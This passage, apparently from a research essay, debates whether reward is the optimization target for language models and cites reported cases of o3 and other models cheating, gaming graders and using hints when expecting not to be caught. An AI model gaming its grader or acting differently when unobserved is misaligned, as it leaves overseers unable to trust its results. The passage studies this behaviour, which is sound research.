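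One critic argued on LessWrong that reward is the optimization target for both humans and language models, that models cheat for this reason, and that Turner's thesis applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. The growing influence of the grader on o3 supports part of this view. But if reward were every trained model's target, it would be hard to explain GPT-5-mini's unprofitable loop or Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to copy cheats that its teammates had got away with. The critic could answer that GPT-5-mini was incompetent and that Opus 5.5 expected honesty to be rewarded, but without a separate test of what each model expected, that answer could explain any behaviour.

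Even when a model clearly acts to please its grader, we may not know why. In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued that the late o3 checkpoint probably wanted reward for its own sake, because a model with a secret long-term plan would not have taken such obvious bait. A reply pointed out that the model often expected not to be caught, or decided that the researchers wanted it to use the hint. The model also had no safety training, so it had little reason to think that openly chasing reward would have bad consequences for it.
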